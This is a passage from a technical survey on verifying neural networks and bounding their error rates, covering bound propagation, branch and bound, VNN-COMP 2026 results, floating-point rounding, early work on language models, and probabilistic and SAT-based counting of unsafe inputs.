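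For additive models, the zero-error question is easy but the exact-threshold question is not. An additive model gives each feature a separate score and answers "yes" if the total is at least zero. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) asked whether fixing some of the features guarantees the model's answer. Suppose a bank requires that its model refuse every applicant who fails an identity check. If each of the other features has only a few possible values, we can find the highest score each one can contribute and add these to the score for failing the check. If the total is below zero, the model refuses every applicant who fails. With 100 yes/no features, this takes about 200 score evaluations, while testing every combination would take $2^{100}$ evaluations of the model.

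The method depends on trying every value of each feature. If features can take very many values and small neural networks compute their scores, the check becomes coNP-hard. Even when each feature has only a few values and the check is easy, it is coNP-complete to decide whether a given feature is redundant, meaning that it never changes the answer.

Counting the combinations for which the model wrongly grants a loan is #P-complete, since exponentially many different sets of scores can add up to almost the same total. Counting them becomes practical if the scores are small whole numbers. With 100 yes/no features and scores between −100 and 100, the total lies between −10,000 and 10,000. A program can go through the features one at a time and record how many combinations lead to each possible total. This takes about 2 million table entries and gives the exact error rate over all $2^{100}$ combinations.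 With 64-bit scores, there are far too many possible totals for such a table.

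## How verification software works despite worst-case hardness

The zero-error problem is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, but existing programs often solve it within minutes for networks with millions of weights. They usually check only a small set of inputs at a time, and most of the networks and properties they handle are much easier to verify than the worst case.

### What verifiers prove

A neural network verifier tries either to prove that a property of the output holds for every input in a given set or to find a counterexample. The most common property is local robustness. For an example $x_0$ of class $c$, it requires that

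$$M(x) = c \quad\text{for every } x \text{ that differs from } x_0 \text{ by at most } \rho \text{ in each coordinate.}$$

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. If each number can change by up to 2, the region around the picture contains up to $5^{3072}$, or about $10^{2147}$, pictures, and a single proof covers them all. But this is a negligible fraction of the roughly $10^{7398}$ possible pictures. A proof for one photograph of a cat gives no information about the error rate on other photographs.

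When a network has few inputs, the region can be much larger. The ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance have five inputs, and a typical property is that the network never advises a turn in one direction under a range of flight conditions. For a small controller, the region can include every state the controlled system can be in. The verifier then answers the zero-error question for that property.

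### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy connects these local proofs to an error rate. It is the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness. If the examples are a random sample from the distribution $D$, certified accuracy gives an upper limit on the adversarial error rate,

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[\,M \text{ errs on some input within } \rho \text{ of } x\,].$$

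This is at least as high as the ordinary error rate, because $x$ itself is one of the inputs within ρ of $x$.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) gives figures for image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. The table shows two of them, each tested on 10,000 pictures with changes of up to 2/255 of the full brightness range. The verifier had a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, since the classifier may or may not be robust on those pictures.

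| Network | Correct | Proved robust | Timed out | Possible robust share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |

The wider network has the lower certified accuracy, but it could be the more robust of the two, because too many of the verifier's checks timed out to determine which is. Across all six networks in the comparison, 2,994 of 60,000 checks timed out, using about 35 days of computing time in total.

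With 10,000 random pictures, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the first network's adversarial error rate is at most about 35%. This bound also applies to the error rate on any distribution made by changing pictures from $D$ by up to 2/255, however the changes are chosen. It is a loose bound on the ordinary error rate, which testing on the same pictures estimates at 16.5%.

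To certify an adversarial error rate below one in a thousand, a tester would need successful proofs for 2,995 random examples in a row, which is far beyond what these classifiers can achieve. A timeout would count as a failure.

### Bound propagation

Verifiers avoid trying inputs one by one by calculating limits on what the network can output. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works out a lowest and highest possible value for each unit, layer by layer. Take a network with one input and two ReLU units,

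$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x), \qquad -1 \leq x \leq 1,$$

and suppose the property is $y \leq 1.5$. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the interval method concludes that $y \leq 2$, which doesn't prove the property. In fact $y$ is the absolute value of $x$ and never exceeds 1. The two units can't both output 1 for the same $x$, but the intervals contain no information about how the units depend on each other.

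Linear bounds keep some of this information. If a unit's weighted sum $z$ can lie anywhere between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

$$\alpha z \;\leq\; \max(0, z) \;\leq\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l} \qquad\text{for any } \alpha \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The upper bound is the straight line that joins the two ends of the graph. In the example it gives $\max(0,x) \leq (x+1)/2$ and $\max(0,-x) \leq (1-x)/2$. The two right-hand sides sum to 1, so the linear bounds prove the property immediately.

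A method called CROWN combines such bounds through all the layers, from the output back to the input. Its successor α-CROWN also searches for the best slope α for each unit, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain. The choice of slope can matter a lot. Consider a network with three units,

$$t(x) = \max(0, x+1) - 2\max(0, x) + \max(0, x-1), \qquad -2 \leq x \leq 2.$$

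The graph of $t$ is a tent with a peak of 1 at $x = 0$. Interval bounds give an upper limit of 4. The linear bounds give $t(x) \leq x + 2 - 2\alpha x$, which limits $t$ to 4 when $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$, and to 2 when $\alpha = 1/2$. No other $\alpha$ gives a smaller limit, so these bounds can't prove that $t(x) \leq 1.5$.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, tested how much of this looseness a better method could remove. They used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds possible for methods of this type that approximate each unit separately. These bounds were only slightly better than those from a much faster existing method. The smallest harmful change an attack found was still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the radius they could prove safe. Methods that approximate several units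 together, as in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026), avoid this limit, but most verifiers deal with the remaining looseness by splitting the problem.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound repeats three steps:

1. Compute bounds for the current region. If they prove the property, this branch is finished.
2. Otherwise, look for a counterexample. If there is one, the search ends and the property is false.
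3. If neither step settles the branch, split it in two, either by cutting the range of an input or by treating a ReLU unit's active and inactive cases separately. Then start again on each half.

In the first example, a split at $x = 0$ is enough even for interval bounds. When $x$ is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0 and the first at most 1, so $y \leq 1$. The same bound holds on the other half by symmetry.

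The tent function also needs only one split. If $x \leq 0$, the second and third units output 0, and the linear bound for the first is $(x+2)/2$, which is at most 1. If $x \geq 0$, the first unit outputs $x + 1$, and the bounds for the whole network add up to $1 - x/2$, which is also at most 1. All three units were undecided at the start, meaning that each could be active or inactive somewhere in the region. The proof therefore needed two branches to cover up to eight possible on-off patterns.

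In general, $k$ undecided units can produce up to $2^k$ branches. Suppose a network adds up the absolute values of 50 inputs between −1 and 1, using two units for each absolute value as in the first example, and we want to verify that the total is at most 50.5. Interval bounds initially give an upper limit of 100 on the total. Each split lowers the limit on its branch by 1, so every branch needs all 50 splits. The search then has $2^{50}$ branches, or about 1.1 quadrillion, and takes about 36 years at a million branches a second. Linear bounds prove the property without splitting, because they give an upper limit of exactly 50.

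No combination of fast bounds and splitting rules can keep the number of branches small for every network unless P = NP. But a somewhat tighter bound can settle a branch many levels earlier, and each level it removes halves the work under that branch.

Splitting on a unit deep inside the network adds a condition to each branch, such as $z(x) \geq 0$. *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that basic bound propagation ignores this condition. β-CROWN accounts for it with a multiplier $\beta \geq 0$. Wherever $z(x) \geq 0$, the output $f(x)$ is at most $f(x) + \beta z(x)$, so an upper limit on the second expression over the whole region is also an upper limit on $f$ within the branch. For example, if $f(x) = -x$ and $x$ lies between −1 and 1, the upper limit on $f$ is 1. On the branch where $x \geq 0$, choosing $\beta = 1$ turns the expression into $-x + x = 0$, which gives the correct limit of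 0.

A verifier that only computes bounds is incomplete, because it returns "unknown" when the bounds are too loose. A verifier that keeps splitting the problem into branches until it reaches an answer is complete, although it may run out of time first. Both kinds are sound if implemented correctly, meaning they never report a proof of a false property. Any branches verified before time runs out still prove that part of the region is safe, which is useful for bounding an error rate.

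### From hours to seconds

Salman and colleagues report that Reluplex, the 2017 verifier by Katz and colleagues, could take several hours to find the smallest harmful change for one example on an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 units. The original verification times on these networks ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers each solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The winner, α,β-CROWN, often needed about two seconds. Part of the improvement comes from faster hardware, since α,β-CROWN ran on a graphics processor (GPU).

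VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification software, has taken place every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in that year's main track. The 2026 edition had 13 verifiers and 24 main benchmarks, with 467 networks and 3,373 problems. The verifier α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of these problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

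| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
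| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16, the largest network in the competition, has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer. α,β-CROWN still solved all of the VGG16 problems, some of which allowed only a single pixel to change. The transformers use more complicated operations than ReLU, such as the softmax in their attention layers, and linear bounds fit these operations less well.

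The 94% figure depends on how the organisers and participants chose the problems. For the vision transformers and both sets of small-image classifiers, the designers removed pictures that basic linear bounds could verify. They also removed most of the transformer problems for which an attack could find a counterexample. The share solved would probably be higher on a random sample of pictures. One benchmark deliberately included checks that had already timed out after 1,000 seconds, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of its 60 problems.

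A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple shows how much branching helps. It runs an attack to look for counterexamples and computes linear bounds, without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of branching because SuperSimple produced no results on several benchmarks. On a malware detection benchmark, it solved 149 of 150 problems, so branching could add little there.

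The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

### Spreading the work over GPUs

Branch and bound suits parallel hardware because each branch is a separate problem. α,β-CROWN processes thousands of branches at once on a single GPU as one large matrix calculation. *FocusBranch* (2026) uses four GPUs to check whether changing a few pixels, by any amount, can change a picture's label. A 784-pixel picture has about 2.4 trillion different sets of five pixels. A proof near the top of the search tree covers many of these sets at once, so even on a single GPU the method is faster than an earlier tool that starts at the bottom.

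Memory is a separate limit, since the network and its bounds normally have to fit on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of dividing them between two GPUs. One of these, dividing the calculation itself, halved peak memory use on a very wide network, from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But they had to use interval bounds for some inner layers to avoid constant communication between the GPUs. On a small six-layer network, this moved the output bounds by up to 792, which made them useless.

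Dividing only the storage of the weights across GPUs left the bounds unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. This saving disappeared once branch and bound started. In one test, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes, while the slopes α for all the branches took up about 1.5 gigabytes. Using more GPUs in this way therefore doesn't yet allow complete verification of much larger networks.

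### Why many problems are easy

A unit that is active throughout the region, or inactive throughout it, computes a linear function there and never needs a split. In the first layer, a change of up to ρ in each input can move a unit's weighted sum by at most

$$\rho \sum_i |w_i|.$$

Suppose a unit has 784 inputs, its weights average 0.05 in absolute value, and its weighted sum is 1 at the example. With ρ = 0.01, the sum can move by at most 0.39, so the unit stays active. With ρ = 0.1, it can move by up to 3.9, so the unit becomes undecided. The possible changes accumulate in later layers, so a larger region adds undecided units throughout the network.

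A benchmark called ReluSplitter gives direct evidence that undecided units cause much of the difficulty. It rewrites a network so that units that were always active or always inactive become undecided, without changing the function that the network computes. A simple way to do this uses the identity

$$z = \max(0, z - c) - \max(0, c - z) + c.$$

If $z$ always lies between 1 and 3, a single active unit can compute it. With $c = 2$, the right-hand side uses two undecided units to compute the same value. On this benchmark, which also includes some original networks, SuperSimple found only 28 of the 96 possible proofs. The two leading verifiers solved all 120 problems.

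Wide margins also help. For the tent function, linear bounds prove $t(x) \leq 2$ immediately, and only a stricter limit requires a split. Similarly, loose bounds can be enough to verify a classifier's prediction only when the correct label scores well above the others.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. In certified training, the program computes bounds on the network's output over a small region around each training example, then adjusts the weights so that even the worst output within the bounds gives the right label. This favours networks with wide margins and tight bounds. Salman and colleagues report that one exact verifier was fast on networks trained with such bounds and much slower on normally trained ones.

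Certified training reduces accuracy. One of the competition's classifiers, trained for changes of up to 8/255, labels only 57% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 95%. Its certified accuracy is 35%. Only 1.3% of its checks timed out, compared with 6.6% for the network of the same design trained for changes of up to 2/255, so the stricter training made verification easier even though the regions were larger.

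Normally trained networks are often not robust, so there is nothing to prove. One competition benchmark combines normal training with two kinds of robust training. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 127 of the benchmark's 180 problems and proofs for only 25. A better verifier could prove robustness for at most the remaining 28.

When a network has few inputs, a verifier can also check its linear regions one at a time. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) does this to prove that a controlled system always settles at its target state. It trains a network to act as a measure of distance from the target, then proves that this measure falls at every point of the chosen domain. Branch and bound has to handle the network and the system's equations together, which makes the bounds loose. Within a single linear region the network's slope is constant, so only the equations are left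 to handle. The *Hyperlyve* program lists the regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools.

### The comparison with SAT solvers

SAT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula has a solution, have a longer record of doing well on an NP-complete problem. Chip designers routinely use them on formulas with millions of variables. Their main technique is conflict-driven clause learning, in which the solver tries values for some variables and works out the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies which of those values caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination for the rest of the search.

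The verifier NeuralSAT applies the same idea to ReLU units. If it finds, for example, that unit 3 can't be active while unit 17 is inactive, it skips every remaining branch with that combination. NeuralSAT came fourth in the 2026 competition, behind verifiers that rely mainly on fast bounds.

Theorists understand some of the limits of SAT solvers. The basic clause-learning method can only produce proofs in a simple logical system called resolution. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially long proofs to show that $n + 1$ pigeons cannot fit into $n$ holes without two sharing a hole. This fact is obvious to people, but a basic solver already has trouble with a few dozen pigeons.

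It is much less clear why industrial formulas are easy. In 2003 Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman suggested that many have a "backdoor", a small set of variables that makes the rest of the formula easy to solve once their values are fixed. Other researchers have pointed out that the variables often form clusters with few connections between them. Neither property reliably predicts how long a solver will take.

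The undecided units of a ReLU network are a backdoor in this sense, because fixing them leaves a linear program. This explains why a problem with ten undecided units is easy, but not why verifiers often succeed with hundreds, where trying every pattern would be impossible. Good bounds make most patterns irrelevant, but no general theorem identifies the trained networks for which this will happen.

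One competition benchmark turns random 3-SAT formulas into networks with one hidden layer, much as the hardness proofs do. Half of its 100 formulas have a solution, and the largest have 100 variables. Four verifiers solved all 100 problems, given about 100 seconds for each. Two others found a solution for every formula that had one but never proved that a formula had none. A modern SAT solver solves a random formula of this size in a fraction of a second, so converting the formula into a network makes it harder to solve in practice.

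### Wrong answers and rounding errors

Verifiers are complicated programs and can have bugs. The competition penalises wrong answers and violations reported without a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one penalised answer, NeuralSAT had 94, and an early version of a verifier called Agate had 955, partly because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. Five of the 13 verifiers, including Vibecheck, had none.

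These counts may include false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the correct answer in advance, so they discover a false proof only if another verifier finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the overall winner reported 123. ACT may have better bounds for transformers, but the designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" would also have scored 200. ACT's result needs independent confirmation because it received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

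One way to find such bugs is to build problems with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks miss. The competition's benchmark of this kind has 60 problems and accounts for α,β-CROWN's only penalty and eight of NeuralSAT's. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues propose another remedy, in which the verifier outputs a proof that a small, separately verified program can check.

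Rounding is a problem even for a verifier without bugs. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A network adds thousands of numbers, and two computers may add them in different orders. Most verifiers ignore these differences and treat the arithmetic as exact.

Rounding also affects what counts as a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly outside the allowed region as counterexamples, so one verifier could prove a property while another refuted it, and both would count as correct. The 2026 competition required the input to satisfy the conditions exactly. If the output missed the required value by at most 0.0001, the answer still earned points but no longer counted as evidence against another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a compromise, because the program that checks the outputs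 also rounds numbers.

Rounding errors cannot invalidate a proof if they are shown to be smaller than the proof's margin. Few verifiers show this. PyRAT does, but guarantees it only on CPUs, not GPUs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) instead treats the network as a C program with its actual arithmetic, and provides 912 test programs with known answers. Most of these are far smaller than an image classifier.

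### The distance to language models

The largest language models with published weights have around a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG16, and verification of such models has hardly begun. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied verifiers to GPT-2 and other small language models. They checked whether a simpler network that researchers use to interpret a layer stays close to the layer's output when words change to synonyms. Because verifiers can't yet handle a whole model, they examined one layer at a time and estimated the range of each layer's inputs from samples. Retraining the simpler network with verification in mind reduced the proved upper bound on the difference between the two outputs by about 90%. This bound measures how faithful the interpretation is and doesn't show that the model's answers are correct.

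Other work on GPT-2 has a similarly narrow scope. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves properties of attention in the first two layers of the 124-million-parameter version, using a handful of sample inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces the part of a GPT-2-sized model that handles quotation marks with a short symbolic program and proves that the result behaves correctly on 1,280 fixed prompts. The paper notes that this does not verify the original GPT-2. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that verifying individual properties will eventually become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

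Besides size, text poses another problem because it has no equivalent of the small box that a verifier can use around an image. Slightly different brightness values still make a picture of the same thing, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only run the model has to try every string in the worst case.

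Ladner and Althoff avoid this problem by collecting the numerical representations of each word's synonyms and verifying everything between them, including many points that correspond to no text. They also found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's most likely next token in 21% of cases. Some of these changes may be harmless, since several next words can be equally good. A change counts as an error only if it makes the answer wrong, and that condition must be written as a formula about the network's outputs before a verifier can check it.

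One of the competition's sentence classifiers decides whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A language model turns the sentence into 30 numbers, which a network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies. A verifier can prove within 20 seconds that the network gives the same answer throughout a box of inputs containing the representations of several rewordings of a question. The proof covers only the small network, so it doesn't guarantee that the language model will place the next user's wording inside the box.

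## Computing a guaranteed range for the error rate

A verifier that finds a counterexample has shown that the model makes at least one error, but the error rate could still be one in a billion or 30%. Other programs compute lower and upper limits on the error rate for a known input distribution. The model passes if the upper limit is below ε and fails if the lower limit is above ε.

### Adding up boxes

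Take the network of two ReLU units that computes $y = |x|$. Let $x$ be uniform on [−1, 1] and count any output above 0.9 as an error, so the true error rate is 0.1. A program can cut the interval into boxes of equal width and compute bounds on $y$ in each. A box is safe if $y$ provably stays at or below 0.9 throughout it, unsafe if $y$ provably stays above 0.9, and otherwise undecided. Then

$$\Pr[\text{unsafe boxes}] \;\leq\; \mathrm{err} \;\leq\; \Pr[\text{unsafe boxes}] + \Pr[\text{undecided boxes}].$$

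| Box width | Boxes | Unsafe | Undecided | Range for the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.125 | 16 | 0 | 2 | 0 to 0.125 |
| 0.0625 | 32 | 2 | 2 | 0.0625 to 0.125 |

At a width of 0.125, the last box runs from 0.875 to 1 and contains both safe and unsafe inputs. Cutting it at 0.9375 produces the first box that is entirely unsafe.

The program needs to halve only the boxes it hasn't decided. Two undecided boxes remain after each round, each half as wide as before, so about 80 boxes are enough to narrow the range to less than one in a million.

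This works so well because the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs consists of two points. With two inputs the boundary is usually a curve, and with three it is a surface. Halving the width of the boxes still halves the undecided probability, but with $d$ inputs it multiplies the number of boxes along the boundary by about $2^{d-1}$. That is a factor of 16 for five inputs, 256 for nine, and about $5 \times 10^{235}$ for a 784-pixel image.

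### Box splitting in practice

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) describes a program that computes output bounds for many boxes at once and always works on the undecided boxes with the highest probability. The probability of a box must be easy to calculate under the input distribution. This is true of independent inputs and of many distributions with dependent inputs.

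Boetius and colleagues proved that the range always contains the true probability and, under mild conditions, shrinks towards it. The program therefore eventually answers the exact-threshold question unless the error rate equals ε, because ε then never leaves the range. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the program does not yet account for rounding errors.

The tests used three of the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs each. A network makes an error when it gives "clear of conflict" the highest score although the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The exact values in the table come from ProVe_SLR, a 2023 program that counts unsafe inputs, which ran on more powerful hardware.

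| Network | Range after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact value | Time for exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| 4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| 5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

An hour is 360 times as long as 10 seconds. By the estimate above, 360 times as many boxes should narrow the range for a network with five inputs by a factor of only $360^{1/4}$, or about 4.4. The first network's range narrowed by that factor, and the other two narrowed by factors of 16 and 5.

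About 5,500 random tests would take a few seconds and give an interval as narrow as the first network's range after an hour, but with only 95% confidence.

To find the program's limits, Boetius and colleagues made a benchmark called MiniACSIncome from US census data. Small networks predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the program has to check whether each network meets a fairness condition: the share of women predicted to have a high income must be at least a given fraction, commonly 80%, of the share of men. The smallest version has one input variable and the largest has eight, including age, education and working hours.

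On a desktop computer without a GPU, the program solved the versions with up to seven variables in less than 30 minutes each. It did not solve the eight-variable version within an hour, although that network has only ten hidden units. The eight variables allow 2.4 billion combinations, which a computer could try in 40 minutes if it ran the network on a million of them per second.

With four variables, network size made little difference to the running time, even at 10,000 units. The number of boxes depends on the shape of the boundary, and the larger networks probably did not have more complicated boundaries, since they were no more accurate on this task.

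### Choosing better cuts

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the location of the boundary to choose where to cut each box, instead of always cutting it in half. The method runs the network on random inputs in the box and keeps mostly those whose outputs are close to the boundary. It then fits a regression tree, which splits data by a series of thresholds, and uses those thresholds as the cuts. The samples only suggest where to cut, and CROWN still has to prove each box safe or unsafe, so a poor sample can slow the method but can't make the range wrong.

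On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, the regression trees left between 1.5 and 7.6 percentage points undecided after 47 to 386 seconds. Halving along the longest side reached the two-hour limit on all nine. This comparison makes halving look worse than it is, because halving has a valid range at any moment but the results don't list one. Boetius and colleagues also got their best results with a different splitting rule. In a separate test on similar networks, where both methods ran for up to half an hour, halving left 1.6 to 23 points undecided and the regression trees left 1.4 to 7.8.

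A controller for landing a rocket, with nine inputs and 100 hidden units, was much harder. The method stopped after 13 to 34 seconds, when every undecided box had a probability below one in a thousand, but 8 to 65 percentage points were still undecided. It could have continued, but a range 65 points wide is useless for checking any realistic threshold. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still explode as the number of inputs grows.

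*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) instead splits on the signs of ReLU units. In the example with $y = |x|$, splitting at $x = 0$ gives two branches, and the network is linear on each. Where $x$ is positive, $y = x$, so the errors are exactly the inputs above 0.9, which have probability 0.05. The other branch adds another 0.05. A single split therefore gives the exact error rate of 0.1, whereas halving boxes only narrows the range.

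For a larger ReLU network, the search ends at the latest when it has fixed the signs of all undecided units, however many inputs there are. Wang and Tsiotras report better results than earlier programs on problems with many inputs, including classifiers for small pictures. But the regions now have slanted sides, which makes their probabilities harder to compute. For general distributions, Wang and Tsiotras suggest numerical integration or random sampling, though with sampling the range is no longer guaranteed.

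### Counting bad inputs with a SAT solver

Another approach estimates the number of bad inputs without finding them all. It requires a model with $n$ input bits and a formula that is true exactly when the model errs. The method adds random parity constraints to the formula. Each constraint includes each input bit with probability one half, and a coin flip decides whether the sum of the included bits must be odd or even. For example, the constraint "$x_1 + x_3 + x_4$ is odd" keeps the input 0010 and removes 1010.

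Each input satisfies a random constraint with probability one half, and for two different inputs these events are independent. Each constraint therefore removes about half of the bad inputs, however they are arranged. A SAT solver then lists the bad inputs that satisfy all the constraints. The method adds constraints if there are too many inputs to list and removes some constraints if there are no inputs left. Once the number of remaining inputs is manageable, the method doubles it once for each constraint to estimate the total number of bad inputs.

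Suppose a model with 40 input bits errs on $2^{20}$ inputs, an error rate of about one in a million. After 14 constraints, 64 bad inputs remain on average. If the solver finds 61, the estimate is $61 \times 2^{14} = 999{,}424$, about 5% below the true number of 1,048,576.

To see how reliable this is, let $B$ be the number of bad inputs, $m$ the number of constraints, $S$ the number of bad inputs left and $\mu = B/2^m$ its average. Because any two inputs survive independently, the variance of $S$ is at most μ. Chebyshev's inequality then gives

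$$\Pr\left[\,|S - \mu| \geq \tfrac{\mu}{2}\,\right] \;\leq\; \frac{4}{\mu}.$$

With μ = 64, the chance that the estimate is off by half or more is at most 1 in 16. Taking the median of nine independent runs lowers this bound to about 1 in 10,000. A full analysis also has to cover the search for the right number of constraints.

ApproxMC, the leading program of this kind, lets the user choose the accuracy and the risk of error. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for ApproxMC by which an estimate within a factor of 1.8 requires the solver to list up to 72 solutions per run. The number of solver calls grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

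### Why an NP solver is enough

Each time the method calls the solver, it checks whether there is another bad input that satisfies a set of constraints, which is an NP problem. Exact counting is #P-hard because it has to distinguish $B$ bad inputs from $B + 1$, which random halving can't do. If a randomised method with an NP solver could count exactly, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse by Toda's theorem.

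An approximate count is enough for the gap question. With a slack of half of ε, the method has to tell an error rate of 0.5ε from one of 1.5ε. These differ by a factor of 3, so an estimate within a factor of 1.7 is accurate enough. This works for any ε, including $2^{-100}$, which is far too small for random testing. The gap question therefore needs only randomness and a solver for NP problems, whereas the exact-threshold question is PP-complete.

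The solver can still take exponential time, and the parity constraints make its work harder. Each constraint involves half of the input bits on average, and the solver can't infer anything from it until it has fixed all but one of those bits. ApproxMC therefore uses a SAT solver with special support for parity constraints.

Tan and colleagues proved ApproxMC's guarantee in the proof assistant Isabelle and wrote a checker for individual runs. Given the same time and memory as the counter, the checker confirmed 84.7% of the runs that came with certificates. While building the checker, they found a bug in the SAT solver and several small flaws in ApproxMC. A confirmed count can still be wrong, because ApproxMC uses random constraints and its guarantee is therefore probabilistic.

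### Binarised networks

*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) introduced NPAQ, the first program to apply this method to neural networks. NPAQ handles binarised networks, whose weights and unit outputs are all −1 or 1. Each hidden unit outputs 1 if enough of its inputs match its weights, a condition that is easy to write as a logical formula. The formula needs extra variables for the hidden units, but the input fixes their values, so counting the different inputs among the solutions still gives the right number.

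Baluta and colleagues proved that counting exactly how many inputs have a given property is #P-hard, even for binarised networks. Their reduction turns any formula made of clauses into a binarised network and a property, so that the number of inputs with the property equals the number of solutions to the formula.

Baluta and colleagues tested NPAQ on 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters, trained on handwritten digits or census data. It solved 97.1% of 1,056 counting problems within 24 hours each, and its running time didn't depend on the size of the count. In one application, they counted the small changes to a picture that made a network misclassify it. Networks trained with two defences against such changes were less robust than undefended ones.

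NPAQ's results do not carry over to ordinary networks. Converting a network to binary weights changes which inputs it gets wrong, as Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*.

### Counting for ordinary networks

Marzari and colleagues proved that counting the inputs on which a general network violates a property, with each input rounded to a fixed number of digits, is #P-complete. They named this problem #DNN-Verification. The logic-gate networks described earlier also show directly that the problem is hard, since counting their errors on inputs of 0 and 1 means counting the variable settings that make a formula false.

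The exact algorithm uses a verifier to check whether a region contains an unsafe input and whether it contains a safe one. If it contains both, the algorithm cuts the region in half and repeats. This took more than three hours on networks with two inputs and 64 hidden units, and did not finish in 24 hours with five inputs.

They therefore added a randomised version, CountingProVe. It cuts the region so that a sample of unsafe inputs divides evenly, keeps one side at random, and repeats until the remaining piece is small enough for an exact count. It then doubles this count once for each cut. On average, the result equals the true number of unsafe inputs, even if the cuts divide them unevenly.

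To get a lower limit, the program divides each estimate by $2^{0.02}$. By Markov's inequality, the result is then too high with probability at most $2^{-0.02}$, or 98.6%. This guarantee is very weak for one run, so the program takes the smallest of 350 results, which is too high only if all of them are. The probability of that is at most $2^{-7}$, or 0.8%. Counting safe inputs in the same way gives an upper limit. Marzari and colleagues state at least 99% confidence for the resulting interval, but the error probabilities of the two limits add up to as much as 1.6%, so the argument supports only 98.4%.

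On the ACAS Xu networks in the main comparison, CountingProVe took about four hours and gave intervals 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points wide, such as 2.35% to 5.22%. At an error rate near 4%, 10,000 random tests would take seconds and give an interval about one percentage point wide with 99% confidence, which is at least as high as CountingProVe's.

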